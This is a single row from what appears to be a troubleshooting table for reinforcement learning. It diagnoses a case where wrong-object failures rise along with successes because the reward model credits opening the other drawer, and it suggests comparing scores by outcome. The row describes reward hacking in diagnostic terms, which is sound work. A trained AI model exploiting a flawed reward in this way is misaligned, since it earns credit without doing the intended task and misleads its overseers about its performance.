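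| Successes and wrong-object failures rise together in training | The reward model gives credit for the other drawer | Compare average scores by outcome |
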